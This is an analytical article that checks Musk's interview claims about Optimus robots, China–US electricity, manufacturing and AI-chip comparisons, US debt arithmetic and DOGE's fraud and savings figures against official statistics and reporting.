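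Tesla doesn't yet make any money from the robots. Musk expects to deliver the first ones to other companies around the end of 2027. Tesla's operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter, to $718 million, as research spending rose 69%, though Optimus is only one of several expensive projects. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) describes Musk as betting Tesla's future growth on humanoid robots rather than cars.

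The robots do little useful work either. In January 2026 Musk admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. By August, according to The Information, Tesla used most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories did specific, preprogrammed tasks under supervision in tightly controlled areas.

Musk guessed that Optimus 3 could do 10 to 20% of the human work at a Gigafactory, one of Tesla's largest plants. In a factory with 20,000 workers on 40-hour weeks, that is the work of 2,000 to 4,000 people. About 570 to 1,140 robots could do it if they matched a person's pace for 140 hours a week, and Tesla could build that many in a few weeks at the August rate. If Optimus could already do what Musk described, Tesla would have had enough robots by the autumn to show it in at least one factory, so the constraint is their skill and reliability rather than their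 number.

Chinese companies have sold far more humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, including around 5,200 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree. Unitree put its own shipments at more than 5,500, so the counts are uncertain. The prices Patel mentioned, $6,000 and $13,000, match those of Unitree's two cheapest humanoids, the R1 and the G1. Musk replied that these are small robots without much intelligence or dexterity, and that Optimus would cost more, "but not a lot more".

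| Maker | Built | Sold | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | None to other companies | Mostly testing and training; a few supervised factory tasks |
| Unitree | More than 6,500 in 2025 | More than 5,500 in 2025 | Mostly research and education |
| AgiBot | More than 5,000 in total by December 2025 | About 5,200 in 2025 (Omdia) | Reception, shows, data collection and some factory work |

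Universities buy the G1 as research equipment, so these sales are weak evidence that humanoids can replace labour. Fewer robots have done paid work, and only in narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins in a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. An executive at the Chinese maker UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its factory robot was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at tasks such as stacking boxes. Musk says nobody is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics look at least as far along.

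None of these counts would show that Musk's loop had started, because people could build a million robots a year by hand and customers could buy them all for warehouses. A direct measure would be the share of the work of making an Optimus, from its parts to final assembly, that other Optimus robots do without supervision, but Tesla doesn't publish it. A rougher sign would be Tesla's output of cars and robots per employee, which Musk expects to rise "dramatically" even as the company hires more people. Conventional automation could also raise that number, so a rise would be evidence for the loop only if Tesla also showed which machines were doing the work.

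## What national statistics say about China and the United States

Musk wants Optimus partly because he thinks the United States cannot keep up with China without it. He said China "will utterly dominate" unless the US makes breakthrough innovations. China already dominates metals, solar cells and electric cars. It generates about 2.5 times as much electricity as the US, though Musk predicted three times as much for 2026. But its workers produce far less on average than Americans do, it has far fewer advanced AI chips, and its best AI models are some months behind the best American ones.

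In Patel's transcript, Musk says China leads in energy, mining and refining, the "foundation layers" of an economy, so almost any product will have Chinese content. He calls electricity "a reasonable proxy for the economy" and reasons that a country with three times the electricity has roughly three times the industrial capacity. He also thinks the Chinese work harder, so only robots could make up for America's smaller population. When Patel asks whether China would otherwise lead in AI, electric vehicles and humanoids, Musk agrees.

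His condition makes the forecast hard to test because almost any American success could count as a breakthrough. The figures behind the forecast are easier to check.

### Three times the electricity

China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That is about 2.5 times the roughly 4,260 terawatt-hours that American power companies generated, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). The American figure leaves out rooftop solar panels and the generators that factories run for themselves. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, put the ratio at 2.4.

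The ratio has hardly moved in 2026. 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), from China's National Energy Administration, reports that electricity use grew by 3.7% in the first ten months. Output from the larger producers grew by only 1.8%, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026), but that figure excludes most rooftop solar. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that American output will rise by 2.7% this year, to almost 4,390 terawatt-hours. With either Chinese growth rate, the ratio for 2026 is about 2.5. To reach three, China would have had to generate about 25% more than in 2025.

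Musk may have been thinking of capacity instead of output. China had 3,891 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, about three times the roughly 1,300 GW in the United States. Almost half of China's capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their rated capacity.

China could still reach three times American output later. That would take about five years if Chinese output grew by 4.8% a year, as it did in 2025, and American output grew by 1.2% a year, the rate the EIA forecasts for 2027. At the 2026 growth rates of 3.7% for China and 2.7% for the United States, it would take nearly 19 years.

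### Is electricity a good measure of an economy?

A country's electricity output often grows at about the same rate as its economy. In 2025, China's electricity output rose by 4.8% and its gross domestic product (GDP) by 5.0%. Electricity output is much less useful for comparing the economies of different countries. China generates about a third of the world's electricity but accounts for only about a sixth of the world's economic output, according to the Chinese government. The table compares China with the US, using the National Bureau of Statistics' figures for China and rounded federal figures for the US.

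| 2025 | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 10,575 TWh | 4,260 TWh | 2.5 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | $19.6 trillion | $31 trillion | 0.6 |
| Value added by industry | $5.8 trillion | $3.8 trillion | 1.5 |
| Vehicles built | 34.8 million | 10 million | 3.5 |
| Population | 1,405 million | 342 million | 4.1 |
| Births | 7.9 million | 3.6 million | 2.2 |
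| GDP per worker | $26,000 | $190,000 | 0.14 |

Value added is an industry's sales minus what it pays for materials and parts. Industry here includes mines and utilities as well as factories. For factories alone, the ratio is about 1.6.

Much of the difference comes from how each country uses its electricity. Industry uses 63% of it in China and about a quarter in America. Chinese industry uses more than six times as much electricity as American industry and produces about one and a half times the value. Aluminium is an extreme case. China smelted 45 million tons of it in 2025. At about 13.5 megawatt-hours per ton, that took about 600 terawatt-hours, or nearly 6% of the country's electricity, while the metal was worth about 0.6% of GDP.

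The weather also affects the figures. 王 (2026), in *今年前10个月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%*, reports that Chinese households used 6.4% less electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because October 2025 was unusually hot. Energy-intensive industries used less power than a year earlier for the third month in a row, while high-technology and equipment manufacturers increased their use fastest. As Chinese industry moves towards high-technology goods and equipment, its electricity use will understate how fast its output is growing.

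Musk's conclusion is closer to the truth than his method. Market exchange rates understate how much China makes, because its goods are cheaper. The economist Richard Baldwin estimated that in 2020 China accounted for 35% of the world's gross manufacturing production and the US for 12%, a ratio of about three. Gross production counts a part again each time a company sells a product that contains it, so it overstates the output of countries with long supply chains. Depending on the measure, China's factories produce 1.5 to 3 times as much as America's.

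### Metals, cars and robots

Musk said China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, or about 67% of the total. The International Energy Agency found that China was the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals it studied, with an average share of about 70%. The exception is nickel, where Indonesia leads, though Chinese companies own most of its smelters. Musk's figure is too high for the metals that industry uses in bulk. China makes about half the world's refined copper, slightly more than half its steel and about 60% of its aluminium.

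Musk was right that China refines about 98% of the world's gallium. But the world uses less than 1,000 tons of it a year, mostly in specialised chips and LEDs, and ordinary solar cells need very little. Refiners extract gallium as a by-product of making aluminium, and other countries could do the same if they were willing to pay more. Relying on China is still dangerous in the short run. China banned gallium exports to the US in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later.

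Musk's account of rare earths was out of date. He said the US mines the ore and ships it to China for refining. MP Materials, which owns the main American mine, stopped those shipments in April 2025 and now refines part of its output itself. That July, the US Defense Department agreed to become MP's largest shareholder and guaranteed the company a minimum price. China still refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, but the MP deal suggests that money and guaranteed buyers can start to rebuild the industry without humanoid robots.

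BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, had already passed Tesla when Patel said it was reaching Tesla's level. BYD sold about 2.26 million fully electric cars in 2025, while Tesla delivered 1.64 million. The "massive flood" of Chinese vehicles that Musk expected had also begun, since China exported about 7 million vehicles that year, a fifth of those it built. Few went to the US, which puts a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. Chinese production statistics also include about half of Tesla's own cars, which are built at its Shanghai factory.

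China's lead in solar cells is even larger. The country made 833 GW of them in 2025, more than eight times the 100 GW a year that Musk wants for his satellites.

China also leads in robots, which makes them an odd solution for America. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, compared with 34,000 in the US. China's production of industrial robots rose 28% in 2025, and its companies ship most of the world's humanoids. Musk's plan requires a robot that is far better than any sold today and that Chinese companies could not quickly copy.

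### People and what they produce

China has 4.1 times America's population, as Musk said. He argued that if productivity per person were equal, the US would do a quarter as much as China, and that China might be more productive. The average Chinese worker produces about a seventh as much as the average American worker at market exchange rates, and less than a third as much after adjusting for China's lower prices. The gap is narrowing, since China's output per worker grew by 6.1% in 2025.

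Statistics can't measure work ethic, but they support Musk on hours. Employees of Chinese companies work about 49 hours a week, while private-sector employees in the US average about 34, a figure that includes part-timers. These longer hours make the gap in output per hour wider than the gap in output per worker. Many Chinese still work on small farms or in simple services, so the national average is a poor guide to the best factories, and a BYD plant may well be as productive as an American one.

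Musk was nearly right about births in the US. The country's fertility rate fell below replacement in 1972 and has stayed there almost every year since, and government forecasters expect deaths to exceed births from around 2030. But China's figures are worse. Deaths there exceeded births by 3.4 million in 2025, and women now have about one child each on average, compared with 1.6 in the US.

Mowshowitz made the same point when he asked whether Musk had seen China's fertility figures. Fertility matters over several decades, but much less over the few years Musk was discussing, because children born in 2025 won't start work until the 2040s. China still has 851 million people aged 16 to 59.

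Mowshowitz's other objections apply sooner. He doubts that the US will "run out of humans", because many people would gladly move to America and take these jobs. He also points to China's many unemployed young people. Youth unemployment in Chinese cities reached nearly 19% in August 2025, not counting students, which suggests that China has more workers than its companies now want to hire. Immigration could add American workers much faster than births could, though net migration to the US fell steeply in 2025 and raising it again would require a policy change.

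Refining is a particularly weak example of a labour shortage. Musk said few Americans are "pining to refine", but a modern lithium refinery like Tesla's needs only a few hundred workers, and more than 7 million Americans were unemployed in 2025. Refinery builders have more trouble with permits, the cost of capital and Chinese competitors who can undercut them than with hiring. Robots might lower construction costs, but they wouldn't protect a refinery from a fall in the price of lithium.

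Mowshowitz also thinks Musk has "terminal hardware manufacturing brain", meaning that he undervalues everything an economy produces apart from physical goods. Musk included Apple in his list of companies with mostly digital output. When a Chinese factory assembles an iPhone, the electricity it uses counts towards China's total, but much of the phone's value goes to the people in California who designed it.

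### Chips and models

China's electricity has not given it more AI computing than the US. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch AI, identified the cooling units on each roof in satellite images. They used the units' size and number to estimate how much power the computers could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

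They estimated that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000), a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

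China has more power available for AI than its chips can use. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, well below the total at Colossus 2 alone. Running them all would take about 1.4 GW at the Horinger site's power use per chip, or little more than a thousandth of China's average electricity output.

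Huawei's chips also need more power for the same work. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a rack of Nvidia's GB300s uses about 0.8, partly because the site's figure includes networking and storage. Even so, if both countries used the same share of their electricity for AI, China's less efficient chips would cancel out most of its advantage in electricity.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei is so short of chips that it has shelved plans to sell them worldwide.

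Musk expected China to be making "pretty compelling chips in three or four years", or between February 2029 and February 2030. He thought the main obstacle was access to the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which the Dutch company ASML makes and China is not allowed to buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip and might not do so until 2030.

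Another obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need stacked beside them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking its circuits vertically, and the first AI chip built this way is due in 2030. Musk's date is plausible for a good Chinese chip, but probably too early for China to make enough of them to rival Nvidia.

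China is closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, estimates that American models lead by nine months, up from between three and six. Parekh says China has stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and training its models on the answers of American ones.

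Rented chips don't appear in China's electricity statistics because they draw their power abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold fewer than a million 910C chips in total by March. According to Parekh, the US government and American AI companies moved in November to block all three sources. If they succeed, China's lag in models should grow.

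### Export controls and solar tariffs

Collison asked Musk whether the US should ban more exports, since its existing bans seemed to have worked on leading-edge chips and turbine engines. Musk avoided the question and said that China is advanced in most kinds of manufacturing. But he had already said that China would produce "vast numbers of chips" if it could buy the machines that make the finest circuits, which implies that the ban on exporting those machines works.

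The chip shortage supports the same conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But export controls also guarantee Huawei a home market without Nvidia and give China a strong reason to build its own machines. The controls delay China by several years, which is most useful if those years decide who leads in AI.

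Musk was clearer about solar tariffs, which he called "nuts". He accepts tariffs that offset another country's subsidies, but said Colossus would have been much easier to run on solar power without the solar tariffs. He put the rates at several hundred percent, which is right for some exporters. In April 2025 the US set duties that ranged from about 15% for one maker in Malaysia to more than 3,500% for makers in Cambodia.

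The tariffs add little to the cost of AI, despite those rates. Panels cost about $0.27 per watt in the US in 2025 and about $0.10 in China. A gigawatt of steady power takes 4 GW of panels, so the difference is around $700 million. That is less than 2% of the $37.6 billion that Forethought estimates a gigawatt data centre costs over five years. Removing the tariffs would probably help more by letting companies get large numbers of panels quickly than by lowering costs.

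When Collison asked what else he would change, Musk mentioned permits but doubted there was "that much that the government can actually do". Mowshowitz found this doubt odd, and it is hard to reconcile with Musk's complaints about tariffs, permits and utility regulators.

### The best case for Musk

China's electricity output is growing much faster than that of the United States in absolute terms. It grew by about 480 terawatt-hours in 2025, while the EIA expects American output to grow by about 115 terawatt-hours in 2026. Yew and Wen report that China plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Musk has predicted elsewhere that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power.

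The chip shortage hides this advantage for now. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum discussion of a Huawei server system, thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the US in computing and AI after 2030. The contributor reasoned that by then China might have its own advanced lithography machines, while American companies would be running into power shortages that China doesn't have. This forecast depends on both things happening, and American companies have several years to build power plants.

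AI could also make Musk's focus on hardware more reasonable. If it can write software and design chips cheaply, as he expects, the digital work in which America leads will become less valuable. Metals, electricity and factories will still be scarce, and China has more of all of them. American GDP would then be a poor guide to which country could build more robots.

Comparing only these two countries also leaves out the allies America's lead depends on. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using Dutch machines and Korean memory. As long as those countries cooperate, the US can draw on far more industrial capacity than its own statistics show. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the US supply of advanced chips, however much electricity the US had.

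## US debt and the DOGE cuts in projections and audits

Musk said America is "1000% going to go bankrupt as a country" without AI and robots, and that "Nothing else will solve the national debt." The debt is growing faster than the economy, which is a real problem. But based on official figures from February 2026, economic growth of about 6% a year, before adjusting for inflation, would be enough to hold the debt steady relative to the economy. Congress could also do this by raising taxes or cutting spending. Musk's estimate of half a trillion dollars a year in fraud is near the top of an official range, but DOGE recovered very little of that money.

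### Debt, interest and defence

Press reports around the time of the interview put US federal debt at $38.5 trillion. *Financial Audit* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives $37.6 trillion at the end of September 2025. By 27 November 2026 the debt had reached $40.82 trillion, $2.43 trillion more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *US federal debt reaches $40.82 trillion on Nov. 27, Treasury says* (2026).

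About $33 trillion of that is debt held by the public, meaning investors outside the federal government. The government owes the rest to its own funds, such as Social Security's. Economists mostly use debt held by the public, which is now about 100% of GDP.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts net interest at $970 billion and defence spending at $893 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Gross interest, which includes what the government pays its own funds, was $1.2 trillion. So Musk was right that interest exceeds the military budget, and also that it exceeds a trillion dollars, if he meant gross interest.

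Ma (2026) reported in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* that net interest rose to $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026. CBO had expected defence to cost $885 billion. Congress can approve more than the Pentagon spends in a year. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*, describe a $1.5 trillion request for 2027 as nearly 50% above current funding, which puts current funding at about a trillion dollars, as Musk said.

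### How much growth would steady the debt

A country can carry a larger debt if its economy is larger, so the usual measure is the ratio of debt to GDP. The change in that ratio over a year is

$$\Delta b = \frac{i-g}{1+g}\,b + p$$

Here $b$ is the ratio at the start of the year, $i$ is the average interest rate on the debt, $g$ is the growth rate of GDP before adjusting for inflation, and $p$ is the primary deficit (spending excluding interest, minus revenue) as a share of GDP.

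CBO's February projections for fiscal 2027 start with a ratio of 100.6%. They imply an interest rate of about 3.45% and growth of about 4.3%, with a primary deficit of 2.3% of GDP. The ratio therefore changes by

$$\frac{0.0345-0.043}{1.043}\times 100.6 + 2.3 \approx -0.8 + 2.3 = 1.5 \text{ points},$$

which matches CBO's forecast of 102.1%. Growth above the interest rate takes 0.8 points off the ratio, but new borrowing adds 2.3.

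GDP would have to grow by about 5.9% for the debt-to-GDP ratio to stay level. With inflation at 2.3%, that is real growth of 3.5%, roughly twice the 1.8% CBO expects.

According to Ma, GDP grew by about 6% in fiscal 2026 before adjusting for inflation and about 2% after. On CBO's February figures, 6% growth would have been enough to keep pace with the debt, but the deficit was $1.99 trillion instead of $1.85 trillion. GAO's *Financial Audit* of November 2026 reports that debt held by the public rose by about $2.1 trillion, or 7%, so it grew faster than the economy.

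Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks 3% growth would be enough to "grow our way out". CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, puts the growth needed at 5 to 6% and calls it "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone could steady the debt (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Swagel's figure agrees with the calculation above if he means growth before adjusting for inflation, but it is a much higher requirement if he means real growth.

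The double-digit growth Musk expects would pass either test. Suppose real growth jumped to 10%, inflation was 2%, taxes stayed at 17.7% of GDP, and spending apart from interest followed CBO's dollar projections. If interest rates didn't rise, the whole budget would be in surplus by the fourth year.

That is the best case for Musk, and it depends on three things that such fast growth would probably change. The table shows the debt ratio over ten years, starting from 100.6% and assuming 2% inflation and a primary deficit that stays at a fixed share of GDP, so spending grows with the economy.

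| Real growth | Average interest rate | Primary deficit, share of GDP | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (CBO) | 3.45% | 2.1% | 118% |
| 3% (Bessent) | 3.45% | 2.1% | 106% |
| 10% | 3.45% | 2.1% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.1% | 102% |
| 10% | 3.45% | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 128% |

CBO's own forecast for 2036 is 120%, slightly above the first row, because it expects interest rates to rise. Ten per cent growth cuts the ratio by 40 points if rates stay low, but if the average rate rises to 10%, the ratio hardly changes.

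### How AI could change the budget

Interest rates would probably rise in an AI boom. Companies would compete to borrow for data centres and robot factories, and people who expected to be much richer would have less reason to save. In standard growth models, real interest rates rise roughly in step with growth. Existing bonds keep their rates until they mature, but Ma reports that about a third of publicly held debt, more than $10 trillion, matures within 12 months. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt alone would cost $100 billion a year.

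Another difficulty is that the government would collect less tax from each dollar of income if AI moved income from wages to profits. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in 82% of federal revenue, and corporate income tax only 7%. Payroll taxes equal about 13.6% of wages and income tax perhaps another 14%, while corporate tax equals about 12% of domestic profits. If ten points of GDP moved from wages to profits, revenue would fall by around 1.5% of GDP, or somewhat less once shareholders paid tax on their gains. A shift twice as large would raise the primary deficit to about the 5% shown in the table. Congress could prevent the revenue loss by taxing profits more.

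Spending would also grow. Social Security ties new retirees' benefits to average wages, so higher wages eventually raise benefits. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, lists longer lives, a smaller workforce and an AI arms race among the things that could use up the savings. Longer lives would mean more years of pensions and medical care.

Economists think AI-driven productivity could cut the deficit by $2.2 trillion, the figure in Bove's title. That is only slightly more than the government borrowed to cover its deficit in fiscal 2026. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated a smaller reduction of about $400 billion over ten years. In *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget* (2026), the budget analyst Jessica Riedl doubts that AI will produce the trillions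 in annual savings needed to avoid hard decisions.

These forecasts assume far less growth than Musk does, so they don't refute his. They do show how unusual his is.

CBO has already counted some of AI's benefits. Its February projections included an explicit assumption about AI and productivity for the first time, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary of an analysis by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Each additional 0.1 percentage point of annual productivity growth reduces deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. If that rule held for large changes, an extra 1.2 points a year would raise real growth to about 3%, Bessent's figure, and keep the debt ratio near 100% in 2036. This result is better than the table's because, under this rule, faster growth raises revenue more than spending.

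But interest rates have risen since February. The yield on ten-year government bonds is above 5%, while CBO had expected 4.1% for 2026. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that if yields stay about one percentage point above CBO's forecasts, interest will cost $2.8 trillion a year by 2036 instead of $2.1 trillion.

Luck also doubts that AI has raised productivity much so far. American output per hour grew by 2.4% a year from 2022, up from 1.3% in 2013–2019. He attributes the increase to companies cutting workers they had kept during the pandemic. Six measures of how much each industry uses AI did not explain which industries improved. His evidence concerns the recent past, and the models have improved quickly since, but it gives little reason to assume that the boom has started.

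### Is AI the only way?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* reports that Bessent has also called growth the only way out of debt. The formula shows that this is wrong, because Congress can hold the ratio steady by reducing $p$ instead of waiting for $g$ to rise.

On CBO's February figures for 2027, the government would need to cut the primary deficit by 1.5% of GDP, or about $500 billion, to keep debt from rising as a share of GDP. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* notes that the average interest rate on the debt passes the economy's growth rate by 2031, after which any primary deficit would raise that share. Eliminating the primary deficit would take about 2.1% of GDP, or roughly $700 billion a year in an economy of today's size.

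Other policies could raise that much money. Federal revenue was about 20% of GDP in 2000, and CBO projected 17.5% for 2026, so returning to the 2000 share would more than close the gap. CBO has estimated that a broad 5% value-added tax, a kind of sales tax most rich countries have, would raise around $3 trillion over a decade. Congress could also repeal parts of the tax and spending law it passed in July 2025, which will add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, before interest. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Federal Policymakers Should Raise Revenue to Address Fiscal and Investment Deficits* (2026) argues for higher taxes, while others would rather slow the growth of Medicare and Social Security.

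US debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974. The economists Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball calculated that it would have fallen only to about 74% without primary surpluses and without the low interest rates and surprise inflation that cost bondholders money. Growth therefore accounted for less than half of the decline.

Musk's claim is more convincing as a forecast about politicians. Neither party has shown much interest in raising taxes on most people or cutting benefits, and Ma notes that President Trump has proposed $5,000 cheques. But if Congress will not act now, it might also spend the proceeds of an AI boom. Tax cuts, a recession and new spending turned the surpluses of 1998–2001 back into deficits within a year.

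### What bankruptcy would mean

The US government can't go bankrupt the way a company can, because no court could take over its assets and divide them among creditors. It also borrows in dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create. Musk made this point when he complained that the federal government "just prints more money".

If investors came to doubt that Congress would ever control the debt, they would demand higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve could hold rates down by creating money to buy bonds, but that would risk high inflation. Inflation reduces the real value of old debt, but this helps the government less because it has to replace a third of its debt every year, and lenders will ask for higher rates on the new bonds. Unchecked borrowing would therefore likely lead to some mix of inflation, higher taxes and less money for other government spending.

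No particular ratio of debt to GDP triggers this. Japan's government has owed more than 200% of GDP for years without defaulting, although it owns large assets and has borrowed mostly from its own citizens.

The United States could default by choice, because Congress limits how much the Treasury may borrow. GAO puts the current limit at $41.1 trillion. The debt is $40.82 trillion and rising by about $200 billion a month, so the Treasury will probably reach the limit around January 2027. It can then use accounting measures to keep paying for a while, but even with AI it would eventually miss payments unless Congress voted to raise the limit.

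### Why cut if growth is coming?

Musk told Patel that waste and fraud are bad in themselves, and that he had also hoped to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" until AI and robots could help. Cutting spending to delay a crisis makes sense if the crisis is close and the savings are large. But CBO expects debt of 120% of GDP in 2036, which is worrying but well below Japan's level. The country can probably wait for double-digit growth without the DOGE cuts if that growth arrives within a few years, and one round of cuts won't cover the gap if it takes decades.

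Mowshowitz thinks the hunt for fraud was a poor use of Musk's political influence, even if it was sincere, because it was never likely to change much. Patel asked why Musk had not targeted tariffs on components instead, or permits, which Musk had complained about earlier. Musk replied, "I'm not the president." That is only partly fair, since DOGE cut staff and contracts without Musk being president.

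### How much fraud is there?

When Patel asked for a total, Musk said GAO had put fraud at roughly half a trillion dollars. GAO published an estimate of $233 billion to $521 billion a year in April 2024, under President Biden, and Musk quoted the top of that range.

GAO used data from fiscal 2018 to 2022, a period that fell mostly under Trump. It includes the pandemic, when the government sent out emergency money with few checks. Criminals took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment programmes alone. GAO started from court cases and investigators' reports, then used a simulation to estimate undetected fraud. The White House budget office disputed the method, but the result is the best government-wide estimate available, and even the low end of its range is a serious loss.

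Agencies also publish estimates of improper payments, which are payments that they should not have made or that were the wrong amount. The total for fiscal 2024 was $162 billion, mostly overpayments. Only some of this was fraud, since many of the payments were honest mistakes or lacked paperwork. But the total leaves out some programmes and much of the undetected fraud, so GAO's fraud estimate can be larger.

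Patel countered that a 2024 inspector general's report put Social Security fraud at $70 billion over seven years. The report actually gives $71.8 billion over eight fiscal years, or 0.84% of benefits paid, and this figure is for improper payments, not fraud. A typical case is someone who went back to work and kept getting a disability benefit until the agency stopped it. Patel was right that Social Security fraud can't account for much of half a trillion dollars, and if anything he overstated the amount of fraud.

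### The dead people in the database

Musk's main example was that Social Security's records listed 20 million people over 115 as alive. In 2023 the agency's inspector general counted 18.9 million people aged about 100 or older with no recorded death. Musk's number is close, but he applied it to a much older group.

Almost none of them received Social Security payments. About 44,000 did, which is plausible because tens of thousands of Americans are over 100. Since 2015, the agency has also automatically stopped payments at age 115.

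Musk said some got payments, but that the main fraud was a "bank shot", in which criminals used these records to pass "are you alive" checks in other programmes. This is possible, and the auditors did find signs of misuse. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and workers reported about $8.5 billion in wages under some 139,000 of these people's numbers. But someone who works under a dead person's number usually pays tax into the system, so the audit is evidence of identity fraud but not of hundreds of billions in false claims.

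Musk has a point about competence. The auditors recommended correcting the records, but the agency had declined, partly because of the cost, which it estimated at less than $10 million. In May 2025, DOGE said that about 12 million people listed as 120 or older were now marked as dead. The correction was worthwhile, but it saved little in benefits because almost none of these people were receiving any.

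### Payment codes and the $750 billion

Musk also credited DOGE with a change at the Treasury that "probably will save $100-200 billion a year". The Treasury's main payment system handles about $5 trillion a year. Agencies using it could leave out the code that links each payment to a budget account until DOGE announced in February 2025 that the code was mandatory.

The rule is sensible because it makes payments easier to trace, but Musk cited no audit for the savings, and their size is hard to believe. Savings of $200 billion would exceed all the improper payments that agencies reported for 2024. A payment without a code can still be legal and correct, since agencies keep their own records of which account it came from. Requiring a code also wouldn't necessarily stop fraud, because a false Medicare claim is paid from the Medicare account and can carry a valid code.

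Musk said the Pentagon can't pass an audit because this kind of information is missing. The Pentagon has failed every audit since 2018, and poor records are a large part of the reason. But it makes many of its payments through its own offices, and auditors also object to how it counts equipment and property, a problem that a Treasury code would not fix.

Finally, Musk estimated total waste and fraud without an audit. He said it would be generous to call the government 90% efficient, and that even then waste and fraud would come to $750 billion a year. That is indeed 10% of $7.5 trillion, but he chose the 90% himself, so the result reflects only his opinion of the government's efficiency. Patel called it a strange way to work out the amount of fraud.

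The budget's composition makes the $750 billion figure less plausible. About $1 trillion is interest owed to bondholders, and another $1.7 trillion is Social Security, which has an error rate near 1%. To reach that total, about 15% of everything else would have to be waste or fraud. That is about twice the top of GAO's range for fraud, which was 3 to 7% of spending.

The claim could still be true of waste, because people disagree about what counts. Someone who thinks a weapons programme or a farm subsidy is pointless can call all of its spending waste. Saving that money would require a vote in Congress rather than a better payment system.

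Musk's comparison with PayPal is better. He said PayPal worked hard to hold fraud to about 1% of payments, and a less careful organisation would lose much more. GAO's range is consistent with his claim.

His estimate also undermines his claim about the debt. If the government wasted $750 billion a year and could stop, it would save more than the roughly $700 billion needed to close the primary deficit, and could then stabilize its debt without AI. Musk can hold both views only if he thinks the waste cannot be cut, which is close to what he told Patel he had learned.

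### What DOGE saved and cost

Musk first spoke of cutting $2 trillion from the budget, then $1 trillion, then $150 billion. By October 2025, DOGE claimed $214 billion in savings on its website. That amount would offset 32 days of debt growth at the past year's rate of about $6.7 billion a day.

Politico examined $32.7 billion of the savings DOGE claimed from cancelled contracts up to July 2025 and could confirm about $1.4 billion, which is what the US government borrows in about five hours. DOGE had often counted the most a contract could cost, including money that agencies were never going to spend. The New York Times found in December 2025 that at least 28 of the 40 largest items on DOGE's list were wrong.

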